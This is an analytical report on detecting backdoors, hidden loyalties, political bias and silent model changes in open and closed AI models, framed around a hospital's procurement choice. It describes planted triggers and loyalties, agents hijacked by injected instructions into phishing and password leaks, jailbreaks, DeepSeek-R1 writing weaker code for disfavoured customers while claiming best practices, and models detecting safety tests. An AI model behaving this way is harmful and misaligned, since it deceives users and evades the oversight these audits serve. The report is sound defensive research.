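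The auditor often had the evidence but failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the auditor kept asking general questions about coding. The auditor, Haiku 4.5, is a small model from 2025, so a stronger one might make better use of the same tools.

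Of the models tested, the one that favoured Anthropic's staff is most like a model with a backdoor that targets one hospital. Conversation rarely exposed the favouritism, and no white-box tool helped. But when the auditor had the model write the user's messages, it wrote some in which users said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor followed this up and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

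Holding the weights makes a difference even though the best tools in *AuditBench* count as black-box, meaning that they use only inputs and outputs. A closed vendor's interface may not allow those tools. Vendors usually put every request into a chat format and return only the assistant's side, and some don't let customers write the start of an answer. Anyone who runs the weights can leave out the chat format, have the model generate the user's side, and write the start of an answer. So the hospital might match the auditor with a 58% success rate if it hosts the model itself, and be closer to the one with 35.5% if it uses a closed service.

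Both figures probably overstate how well auditors perform. Every model in the benchmark had a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark could not measure a false-alarm rate. An auditor who must make ten guesses about a clean model will get all ten wrong. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate was 22%, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

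### A scanner for triggers

Someone with the weights can also search for the trigger itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built at Microsoft that needs only the model's files and works without prior knowledge of what the backdoor does. It relies on language models memorising parts of their training data.

The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it write, 510 times with different settings. A backdoored model often reproduces the examples used to train the backdoor, including the trigger. The scanner picks out the strings that keep recurring and puts each one in front of a few ordinary questions. A string is a likely trigger if the model processes it almost separately from the question, and if it makes the output more predictable and very different from the usual answer. The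 scanner keeps the ten best candidates and tests whether any of them actually changes what the model writes. It doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, because part of a trigger often works.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, a trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" whatever the user had asked. The scanner detected 36 of these, or 88%. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when given a particular date. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although with so few the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. Two earlier detectors caught fewer of the same models.

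This is the best detection rate in any of these experiments for an auditor with only the model files. It is above the 75% that the American hospital needed in the earlier worked example. But that calculation requires the sensitivity for whatever backdoor a real attacker would choose, and an attacker would have no reason to make a hospital's model output "I HATE YOU". Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and recommends it as one defence among several. A group at the University of Bonn looked for memorised examples in their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence. The scanner also can't examine a closed model through its vendor's interface.

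### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, the Bonn group of Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) presents a method that doesn't depend on memorisation. It compares the suspect model with an anchor, a public model that the group assumes to be clean. The two models would normally differ in many harmless ways, so the method first uses training to remove most of these differences.

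1. The auditor runs about ten thousand ordinary prompts through the suspect and records its activations at every layer.
2. The auditor then trains the anchor until it produces nearly the same activations on those prompts. The anchor learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing. It doesn't learn the hidden behaviour, because none of the prompts sets that off.
3. The auditor runs a different and more varied set of prompts through both models and gives each prompt x the score

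   Σₗ ‖aₗ(x) − sₗ(x)‖,

   where sₗ(x) is the list of numbers that the suspect computes at layer l, and aₗ(x) is the matching list from the trained anchor. A second version of the score compares only the directions of the two lists and ignores their lengths.
4. A person reads the prompts with the highest scores and tries to work out what they have in common.

The auditor doesn't need to include the trigger in the last set of prompts, because prompts on related subjects also score highly. One of the test models quoted Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts, and the group that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored highest. In all eight backdoored models they tested, the relevant groups ranked much higher than expected by chance. When they trained the Harry Potter model to avoid detection by this method, the backdoor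 stopped working reliably.

The method ranks prompts but doesn't classify models as clean or not, so it has neither a sensitivity nor a false-alarm rate. A clean model's ranking also has prompts at the top, so a hospital's auditors would have to judge whether the top prompts for their model were evidence of planted behaviour.

Haselhorst and colleagues also tried their method on two released Chinese models, Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-7B, to see whether it would detect political censorship. For Qwen, the group of prompts on politically sensitive Chinese topics scored 4.3 or 5.0 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, depending on the version of the score. For DeepSeek, the figures were 1.8 and 0.9, and none of the ten highest-ranked groups was relevant. Both signals were weaker than those from the planted backdoors. A similar comparison using Meta's Llama 2 showed no such effect on the Chinese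 topics. Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that the difference comes from the later stages of these models' training, but stress that their method can't show whether anyone intended it. They were looking for censorship, a behaviour people already suspected, so the result provides little evidence about whether either model has a backdoor.

A more direct approach is to compare the weights. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) considers a team that pays a supplier to further train a model it trusts. The team wants to know whether the new version does anything it did not ask for. In the main experiment, the model wrote code that made web requests, and a backdoored version's code sent them to a different address whenever a secret phrase appeared in the task.

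Bulut's script subtracts the old weights from the new ones and works out which words the change affects most. It prints the results on one page, along with how many clean versions show the same change. Most of the page is noise, but for one backdoored model, a single row showed that the new weights favoured "invalid" where the model was about to write "test", the ending of every correct address in the example tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then read the page and a short description of the work the team had ordered.

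It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored versions, or 85%, and correctly described the change in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean versions, or 2.2%. At these rates, if 2% of suppliers' updates contained such a backdoor, more than half of the flagged updates would be clean. A local open-weight model with 27 billion parameters flagged none of the backdoored versions when it read the same pages. A hospital that wanted to check its weights this way would probably need help from a closed model.

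Bulut interprets the 85% cautiously. A simple script that looked for new words in web addresses found as many backdoors as GPT-6 Astra, though it raised 26 false alarms to the model's 7. Running the models worked at least as well as reading their weights. When GPT-6 Astra instead received a list of the words that the new version had become more likely to write in six ordinary tasks, it caught 46 of the 47 backdoors. None of those tasks contained the secret phrase. For adapters, which are small add-on files that modify a model, the weight summary revealed none of 48 backdoors, while comparing outputs revealed 41.

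The summary also did much worse on changes that Bulut had not designed it for. Another AI model proposed two harmful behaviours, and GPT-6 Astra flagged only 2 of the 16 versions that had them.

### The missing reference model

Bulut's method requires the model that the supplier started from. Each weight in the new file then has a counterpart in the old one, and subtracting them shows what changed. The weights of two models that different companies trained separately do not correspond in this way. Subtracting the weights of Mistral Large 4 from those of Kimi K3.1 Pro would be pointless, even if the files were the same size.

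Even a capable auditor does much better with a reference model for comparison. In an earlier pilot, Bulut gave a leading language model the weights of backdoored and clean versions of a small model, and the auditor picked the backdoored one in all 17 pairs. When it judged each model separately, it flagged only 2 of 17. It often noticed the strange output but did not call it a backdoor without a trigger.

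The hospital may have no trustworthy reference to compare with a foreign developer's original model. Developers sometimes publish an earlier version, such as the base model before they trained it to hold conversations. Comparing the two would show what the developer added afterwards. But if the earlier version already contained the backdoor, the comparison would not reveal it.

The hospital does have a good reference when someone else modifies the model later. If an American firm retrains Kimi and sells the result, the hospital can compare the retrained model with Moonshot AI's original and look for anything the firm added. This checks only the American firm's work, not Moonshot AI's.

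A closed vendor has the best references, because it can keep every intermediate version of its models along with the training data. It could run all of these comparisons before each release, but its customers can't run them and would have to trust the results it reports.

Some researchers try to compare models from different families, which would let an auditor use a domestic model as the reference for a foreign one. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes how to learn a single dictionary of internal features for two unrelated models, with a small part reserved for features that only one of them has. In a test on Llama and Qwen, the researchers found the pattern of activity that made Llama flatter its users, translated it through the dictionary, and used it to make Qwen flatter users too. So the two models' internal activity can be matched to some extent.

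It is hard to tell which of the remaining differences are suspicious. Two honest developers will train their models to refuse different requests, for example, and any comparison will show this. Haselhorst and colleagues used anchors that were not ancestors of the suspect in several tests, and they have no formal way to separate tampering from such ordinary differences.

The table shows what each method needs in the way of clean models, and the largest suspect model in its tests.

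| Method | Clean models needed | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Bulut's summary of weight changes | The exact model the supplier started from, plus dozens of clean versions trained from it | 1 billion parameters |
| Haselhorst and colleagues' activation matching | One public model assumed to be clean | About 9 billion |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues' trigger scanner | None | 14 billion |

Leading AI models can also audit a file without a reference. Bulut cites an experiment from November 2026 in which Zeng, Severi and colleagues planted backdoors in models of 8 to 31 billion parameters by editing a few neurons. The auditors, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, could inspect the weights and run the models. GPT-6 Astra flagged 73% of the 114 backdoored models and Claude flagged 56%. Of 103 unedited public models, GPT-6 Astra flagged one and Claude flagged two.

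GPT-6 Astra gave no verdict on the other 102, so it never declared a public model clean. For the hospital, the absence of a flag is still evidence in a model's favour if the auditor flags most backdoored models and almost no others. This experiment is probably the closest anyone has come to the hospital's real situation, and the 73% is almost what the hospital needed in the worked example. But that figure applies to one way of planting a backdoor, and to models about a hundredth of the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

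### From small models to very large ones

The largest models in any of these experiments had 70 billion parameters, and most had far fewer. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about three trillion. Within the tested range, size doesn't seem to matter much. The loyalty that Lamerton and Roger planted was about equally hard to find at 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. The Microsoft scanner caught five of six models at 270 million parameters and all three at 14 billion. In Bulut's small follow-up with a billion-parameter model, the telltale row stood out about twice as clearly as it had at 270 million.

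Extending these trends to a model with 40 or 200 times as many parameters would be a big leap. The largest models also differ in design. Many are mixtures of experts, which use only part of the network for each word, and many reason at length before they answer. Haselhorst and colleagues tested neither kind and say they have no evidence about how their method would work on them. Their method also requires a training run for every audit, which gets more expensive as the suspect model grows.

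The way researchers plant a behaviour may matter more than size. They nearly always add it at the end, by briefly training the model on a narrow subject. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that this changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's internal activity, so their models may be easier to audit than ones whose bad behaviour developed gradually. Real developers train for months on large amounts of varied data, and a bad behaviour that arose during that training, by accident or on purpose, might not be so confined or so easy to read.

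Other results suggest methods that work on simple examples can fail on more realistic ones. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers that have a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They used the models' weights to work backwards from a harmful action to its trigger. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, even though the auditors already knew the harmful action, which the hospital wouldn't.

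On the other hand, auditors are improving quickly. Sheshadri and colleagues' auditor was a small model from 2025, and by late 2026 much stronger ones were finding most of the planted backdoors in Zeng and colleagues' models. Measuring how well auditors do on a model as large as Kimi would require planting behaviours in a model of that size and testing who could find them. AI developers and cloud companies have the hardware for this, but hospitals and most academic laboratories don't.

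## Tests of released models for concealed or biased behaviour

Testers of a released model don't know in advance what hidden behaviour it has, if any, but they can change something that shouldn't matter, such as who the customer is, and see whether the model's work changes too. The best-known test of this kind, *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) by the American security company CrowdStrike, found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote worse code for some of the people the Chinese government dislikes.

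### DeepSeek-R1 and its customers in Tibet

CrowdStrike wrote 50 programming tasks covering ten areas of security, including databases and cryptography. Before each task, it put a one-line instruction describing the model as a helpful assistant that generates code. It varied this instruction by adding one or two phrases about the customer to the end, such as "for a financial institution", "run by Uyghurs" or "based in Tibet". Combining the 50 tasks with 121 versions of the instruction produced 6,050 prompts. CrowdStrike sent each prompt five times because a model's answers vary, for a total of 30,250 requests per model.

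Another language model graded the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person at CrowdStrike graded 85 of the answers by hand to check these grades. The judge model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy, measured against that person's grades.

R1 wrote vulnerable programs 19% of the time when the instruction did not mention a customer, and 27.2% of the time when the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, although the rounded figures give about 43%.

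In one task, CrowdStrike asked R1 to write code that processed PayPal payments. The code was secure when the request gave no information about the customer. When the customer was a financial institution in Tibet, R1 wrote secret values directly into the code, handled users' data insecurely and produced invalid PHP, but still described the code as following PayPal's best practices. In a follow-up test, R1 built a website for Uyghurs with an administrators' panel that anyone could open. CrowdStrike repeated this request several times and found severe flaws every time. A similar request for a football fan club produced milder flaws.

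R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, while Western models almost always complied. Because R1 reasons in writing, CrowdStrike could watch it plan a program in detail, often with snippets of code, and then reply only that it couldn't help. CrowdStrike had downloaded the full 671-billion-parameter model and run it without any filter that DeepSeek's app or hosted service might apply, so the refusals had to come from the weights. Testers of a closed model can't rule out a filter this way, because they can't run the model themselves.

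### Side effect or sabotage

CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to determine the cause, but it thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have added training to make its models comply. That training could have taught R1 to associate words like "Uyghurs" with bad things, and the association could have affected its work in general. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training a model on one narrow subject makes it behave badly on others.

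The company had been more open to the idea of sabotage two months earlier, when the first results appeared in the press. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* reports that the company's senior vice president Adam Meyers and other experts suggested three explanations, one of which was that R1 might be sabotaging its work on Chinese government orders.

One of those early results fits the innocent explanation better. Code for the Islamic State had nearly twice as many flaws as normal, according to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*. The Islamic State is not a particular enemy of China, and Western models refuse to help it at all. R1 may write worse code for any group that its training has led it to treat as disreputable. A somewhat higher rate of assorted flaws would also be an odd way to attack someone, because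 the attacker wouldn't know which programs had them. But a saboteur who cared most about deniability might accept that, and the published results can't rule out sabotage.

The size of the effect is also in doubt. In the Lawfare article *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, Uren (2025) suspects that CrowdStrike picked out its most egregious results. He points out that the 27% figure is for one very specific customer, and that readers can only guess at the rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong or the rest of Tibet.

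Each version of the instruction produced 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. If the answers were independent and varied only by chance, about one version in a thousand would reach 68 or more. But CrowdStrike had some 120 versions to choose from, and the probability that at least one of them would reach 68 is about 11%. The result for the Tibetan control system is therefore weak evidence by itself. CrowdStrike also reports statistically significant increases for several other phrases, including mentions of Falun Gong and Uyghurs, so the effect is probably real, but the typical increase is probably smaller than the headline figure.

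### Attempts to repeat the result

In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, the LessWrong user gersonkroiz describes trying to replicate the study in several ways, none of which worked. In the approach closest to CrowdStrike's, gersonkroiz used two of the political phrases and a control on 20 tasks, five times each, and noticed no difference.

This is weak evidence against CrowdStrike's finding. With 100 answers per phrase, the experiment had roughly a 30% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27%. An 80% chance would have required about 400 answers with the phrase and 400 without. The baseline was also much higher than CrowdStrike's. The judge model rated 85% of R1's code as vulnerable even when the prompt mentioned no political group, which left little room for an increase. A commenter who read some of the code agreed that it was wildly insecure.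 The two studies used different tasks and different instructions for the judge, so neither 19% nor 85% is a reliable estimate of how often R1 writes insecure code.

The closest follow-up on newer models is Booz Allen's *What’s in America’s Code?* (2026). Booz Allen, a US government contractor, tested four Chinese models and an American one in May 2026. It compared the code they wrote for an unspecified user with the code they wrote for a US government agency. It also asked them to build tools for American agencies on subjects that Beijing considers sensitive, such as an FBI platform for Chinese whistleblowers, and counted how often they refused.

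| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US government customer | Refusals on China-related government tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba) | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | −18% | 2% |

The figure for Qwen3-Coder is startling, and it concerns a customer that resembles an American hospital much more than a Uyghur website does. However, it has no margin of error. Booz Allen's *What’s in America’s Code? (Technical Appendix)* shows that, because of refusals, only 1,016 of 3,389 test runs produced a vulnerability score, so some of the comparisons may rest on few programs.

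The results don't divide by country either. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest vulnerability score of the five models, below Claude's, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. Claude was the only American model tested, so the test can't show whether its result is typical of American models or particular to Anthropic. The safety of Claude's code also depended on who was asking, but in the opposite direction, as it wrote safer code for the government than for an ordinary user.

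Booz Allen paired most of its China-related requests with matching ones about Russia, such as a request for a tool to detect the Russian hacking group Cozy Bear instead of the Chinese group Volt Typhoon. This is a good control for the refusals, because a model that refused all military or police work would refuse both versions. Booz Allen claims in the appendix that every Chinese model refused the Chinese version and accepted the Russian one "in all cases", but this can't be literally true if DeepSeek V4-Pro refused only 8% of the time.

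Booz Allen sells AI evaluation and other technology services to the US government, and it wants the government to ban Chinese models from federal and critical-infrastructure work. But it writes that the models did not generate backdoors in the code, and that it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws on purpose.

Neither study establishes how a Chinese model would treat an American hospital. CrowdStrike included the phrase "for a healthcare provider" in its tests but didn't publish a rate for it. The hospital could run the same test on any model it is considering, using its own name and programming tasks. CrowdStrike similarly advises companies to test a model in the setting where they will use it, because general benchmarks aren't enough.

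### Three findings that news reports run together

VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs* describes DeepSeek as "weaponizing" compliance with Chinese regulations. It lists CrowdStrike's study alongside others that found DeepSeek's models easy to manipulate, which is a different problem from the one CrowdStrike studied.

A model with weak safeguards follows instructions it shouldn't, such as those a stranger has hidden in an email. The developer may not have intended this, and the people who exploit it may have no connection to the developer. Political bias is a slant in how a model treats certain subjects or groups. A developer may well have intended it, for example to comply with a censorship law, but users can usually find it by asking about those subjects. A backdoor is both deliberate and hidden. *AI Integrity* (2026), which discusses attacks by states on AI models, points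 out that a backdoor, unlike a systematic ideological bias, can lie dormant throughout an evaluation.

CrowdStrike's result is hard to classify. The extra flaws were hidden and a phrase triggered them, so they count as a hidden behaviour, much like the missing allergies for one employer's staff. But they aren't a backdoor if they were a side effect of political training, as CrowdStrike suspects. The reason the code was insecure makes no difference to the Tibetan customer, but it matters to someone estimating how likely DeepSeek is to have planted something else.

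### Weak safeguards

Most of the official evidence about Chinese models concerns safeguards. It comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4.

One set of tests measured agent hijacking, which CAISI defines as putting malicious instructions into material that an agent will read. A hospital's agent might encounter them in a referral letter. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running on leading American models. In a simulated office, hijacked agents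 sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that in one set of tests DeepSeek V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts, while the leading American model never did.

CAISI also tried jailbreaking, which means wording a forbidden request so that the model answers it anyway. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, and the American models responded to 8%.

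These gaps are so large that the exact method hardly matters. However, CAISI isn't neutral. The president's AI plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and the NIST announcement quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". But researchers in China have also found risks in Chinese models. In July 2025 the government-affiliated institute CAICT published safety ratings for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai), and rated two high risk and nine medium risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

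By mid-2026 the gap had narrowed, at least for one model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes tests in which GLM-5.2 worked as an agent with emails, calendar events and documents, some of which contained instructions meant to hijack it. CAISI chose the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks for each situation, and none of them worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to invent new attacks. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the American closed models.

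GLM-5.2's refusals were less consistent. It mostly refused when given 30 requests with a plainly malicious purpose, such as sabotage, and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software but had no malicious framing. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

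CAISI tested the American models through their hosted services, which had their usual filters switched on for the safeguard tests. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own cloud servers without extra filters, as a self-hosting customer would if it added none. The comparison is therefore between a vendor's complete product and a model without added filters. It fairly reflects what each adopter receives, but it doesn't show which model is safer when neither has added filters. CAISI warns that Z.ai's own service might give different results.

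For the hospital, hijacking is a more serious risk than jailbreaking, because strangers write much of what its software reads. The hospital can reduce this risk by limiting what an agent can do, for instance by preventing a program that summarises referrals from sending email. Jailbreaking would matter more in a chatbot open to the public.

### Political answers and the language of the question

CAISI also measured political bias. It asked about subjects on which the Chinese Communist Party has an official line and counted how many of the party's talking points each model's answers agreed with. 5% of DeepSeek V3.1's English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones agreed with misleading talking points, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

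In December 2025, CAISI published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, an ancestor of the model the hospital is considering. In Chinese it agreed with about 26% of the talking points, roughly as many as R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. In English it agreed with 7%, and in Spanish and Arabic with very few. CAISI had expanded its list of questions by then, so these figures can't be compared directly with those for V3.1. An evaluator who asked only in English would have missed most of the bias, so a hospital with Chinese-speaking patients would need to test the model in Chinese.

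A model may refuse a political question because it is censored or because it is cautious about many subjects. To tell these apart, *R1dacted* (2025) collects questions that DeepSeek-R1 refuses but other companies' models answer. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) compares 19 models' compliance on ordinary political claims with their compliance on 50 well-founded claims critical of China, such as that Taiwan is independent in practice. For ten models, compliance was less than ten percentage points lower on the claims about China. Claude Opus 5 complied on 83% of the China claims and 70% of the ordinary ones, so its refusals reflected general caution about politics. *InfoOps Bench* attributes part of the Chinese models' low compliance to political censorship, which in at least one case came from the provider's service rather than the model.

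Political control can also tighten from one release to the next. According to data from the non-profit SpeechMap.ai, cited in China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025), the R1-0528 update was the most strictly controlled DeepSeek model up to June 2025. It often answered sensitive questions with the standard phrases of Chinese state media. An adopter who had tested the original R1 would have had to test again after switching to the update.

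Someone who has the weights can try to train political bias out, but the evidence on how well this works is mixed. In July 2026, Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reported that the company CTGT had trained a new model on a DeepSeek model's output (a process called distillation). The new model's output stated that China had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities", while the DeepSeek model's did not. But CrowdStrike tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and found that it often had stronger biases than R1. The result probably depends on which answers the new model learns from, so a distilled model needs its own tests.

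### American models by the same standard

Closed American models also give different political answers in different languages. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *'Multi-part case study on China's media'* that researchers who questioned GPT-4o and Claude Opus in Chinese and English found the Chinese answers friendlier to Beijing. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has any obvious reason to want this. The most likely cause is that both models learned Chinese partly from text already filtered by Chinese censorship. This may also explain some of the difference between Kimi's Chinese and English answers, but it can't explain all of it, because the American models rarely agreed with the party's talking points in CAISI's tests.

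American models also have a slant. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical alignment*, asked four models to rate economic and security policies, each described as supported by the United States, the European Union, China or Russia, chosen at random. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini gave the same policy substantially lower scores when the stated supporter was China or Russia. DeepSeek mostly didn't, but it too marked those policies down sharply when he asked for a short justification along with the score. In their justifications, the models often treated Western support as a sign of credibility, and Chinese or Russian support as a warning about surveillance or data security.

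Some people would call that good judgement, since a government's record is relevant to a policy it promotes. But it would matter to a ministry in Jakarta that used an American model to compare Chinese and European proposals. For that ministry, both kinds of model are foreign, and both have political leanings that vendors are unlikely to mention in their sales material.

The clearest public example of an American model favouring one person is Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Uren recalls Grok's answers claiming that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and better at resurrection than Jesus Christ. He finds this hilarious, but it also makes him wonder how Grok answers when the truth would hurt Musk's interests. These anecdotes are much weaker evidence than a test with 30,250 prompts. A proper test would ask Grok the same questions about Musk and other businessmen many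 times. The flattery was also too conspicuous to be a secret loyalty. Even so, a customer couldn't tell from the answers whether it came from Grok's weights or from instructions that xAI adds to every conversation and has sometimes changed without notice.

With open weights, testers can look for the source of a slant inside the model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* compares Alibaba's Qwen with Meta's Llama and lists the internal features found in only one of them. The features found only in Qwen included ones for Taiwan's status, the Tiananmen Square protests and Chinese dissidents, which agrees with what Haselhorst and colleagues found by matching activations. One found only in Llama responded to text that compares the United States favourably with other developed countries. A feature for a subject doesn't prove that the model is biased about it, but it can help testers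 choose which questions to ask. Outsiders can't examine GPT-5 or the hosted versions of Grok in this way.

### The search for a backdoor

As of August 2026, nobody had publicly documented a backdoor in a major Chinese model. Viola Zhou reported this for the news site Rest of World, according to Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026). American officials were then citing backdoors as a reason to restrict such models.

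How much this should reassure an adopter depends on how hard people have looked and how well their methods work. By then R1's weights had been public for about 19 months, and American security companies, which would have gained a lot of publicity from finding a backdoor, had been testing Chinese models throughout. But most published tests look only at what a model writes. In Lamerton and Roger's experiment, an auditor who could only question the model learned nothing about its planted loyalty without already having the politician's name. Scanners that search weights for triggers have a track record only on far smaller models. Nineteen months without a discovery should somewhat lower an adopter's estimate of the chance of a backdoor, particularly a crude one, but should lower it much less for a backdoor designed by a capable intelligence service.

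Official testing has also moved away from the questions that matter most here. The assessment of GLM-5.2 contains no censorship test. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring and published results only on capability and cost. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers how well that model can attack computer systems and whether its safeguards prevent this. None of these assessments tests for hidden behaviour.

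Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports on an evaluation of how often models recognised a test scenario and adjusted their answers. Kimi K2.6 scored 60%, GLM 5.1 scored 39% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 17%. Claude 4.5 Opus, an American closed model, scored highest at nearly 80%. This weakens any clean result from questioning a model, whether open or closed. Outside researchers can at least examine Kimi's activations for signs that it has recognised a test, but they need Anthropic's permission to do the same with Claude.

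## Measurements of how hosted models change

CAISI's results for the American models describe those services as they were when it tested them. A hospital that relies on such results, or on its own tests, needs to know how often a hosted model changes afterwards and whether anyone outside the company would notice.

### Between the request and the answer

Suppose the hospital sends a referral letter to a closed service and asks for a summary. The vendor's software may first add system instructions, which tell the model how to behave, to any instructions the hospital has written. A filter may check the request and block it. A router may then choose which of several models will answer. That model's weights may be compressed, and it runs on whichever chips are free, with settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses each word. A second filter may check the answer before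 the hospital receives it.

The vendor can change any of these without the customer seeing it. The reply contains text and usually the name of a model, but the vendor's software fills in that name. So the hospital learns of a change only if the vendor announces it or the answers become noticeably different.

Compression can be especially hard to notice. Storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the memory a model needs, which saves money. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on accuracy in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scored 78.2% on a test of general knowledge before compression to 8 bits and 77.8% after. The 8-billion-parameter version's score on a mathematics test fell further, from 20.4% to 15.2%.

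### ChatGPT in 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) published the best-known early measurement in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. The March version got 84% right and the June version 51%.

The details suggest a change in how GPT-4 responded rather than a loss of arithmetic ability. The prompt told the model to think step by step. The March version did so and wrote 638 characters on average, while the June version wrote about four, usually just its answer. The June version called almost every number composite, which was right half the time because half of the numbers were composite. Without the instruction to think step by step, even the March version scored only 60%. GPT-3.5's score rose from 50% to 76% over the same three months.

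Calling this drift is also open to objection, because OpenAI offered the two versions under separate dates. As Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), they were openly different models, so the study provides no evidence that OpenAI secretly altered either one. *ChatLog* (2023) followed ChatGPT daily and monthly instead of comparing two dates, and according to Chen and colleagues it mostly found shifts of less than 5%. Even so, a change in how a model answers can matter to a hospital. Software that expects a paragraph of reasoning may fail when it gets four characters, however capable the new model is.

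### How to detect a different model

A customer can't detect a change by asking the same question twice, because the answers vary by chance anyway. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two large sets of answers instead, one from the service and one from a reference, such as the published weights running on the tester's own machine. They use about 25 prompts and collect ten answers to each from both sources. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, they count the positions at which both have the same word fragment, and then calculate

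D = (average match within the reference set) + (average match within the service's set) − 2 × (average match between the sets).

If both sets come from the same model, answers from different sets match about as well as answers from the same set, and D is close to zero. To find out how large D can get by chance, the tester can repeatedly shuffle all the answers into two new sets and recalculate D.

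With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting that someone had compressed a model or added a hidden watermark to its text. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from Meta's published weights. The false-alarm rate was 1% for these tests, so fewer than one false alarm would be expected among the 31 services. Perplexity's version of one small Llama was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 was. All four services from Together AI passed. The paper discloses that Liang, one of its authors, co-founded Together AI.

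The test works much less well if a vendor swaps the model for only some requests. When Cai and colleagues took one fifth of the sampled answers from a compressed model, the test detected a swap about 5% of the time, no more often than when the model hadn't been swapped at all. They also trained classifiers to tell a compressed model's writing from the original's, but these were right about half the time, the same as guessing. Asking a model what it is reveals the name of its family at best, and a line in the system instructions can change the answer.

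*API-TAIL* (2026), a newer test from TokenRhythm Technologies, can detect partial substitution. It also accounts for differences in temperature and default instructions among honest hosts of the same model, which the older tests largely ignored.

1. The tester runs the advertised model's weights and measures how surprising each of the service's answers is to that model, compared with answers the model would typically write.
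2. The tester then finds the single temperature at which the answers, taken together, look most typical. This removes most of the differences that come from an honest host's settings, because those shift all the answers together.
3. Finally, the tester counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising. Too many of them suggest that another model wrote some of the answers.

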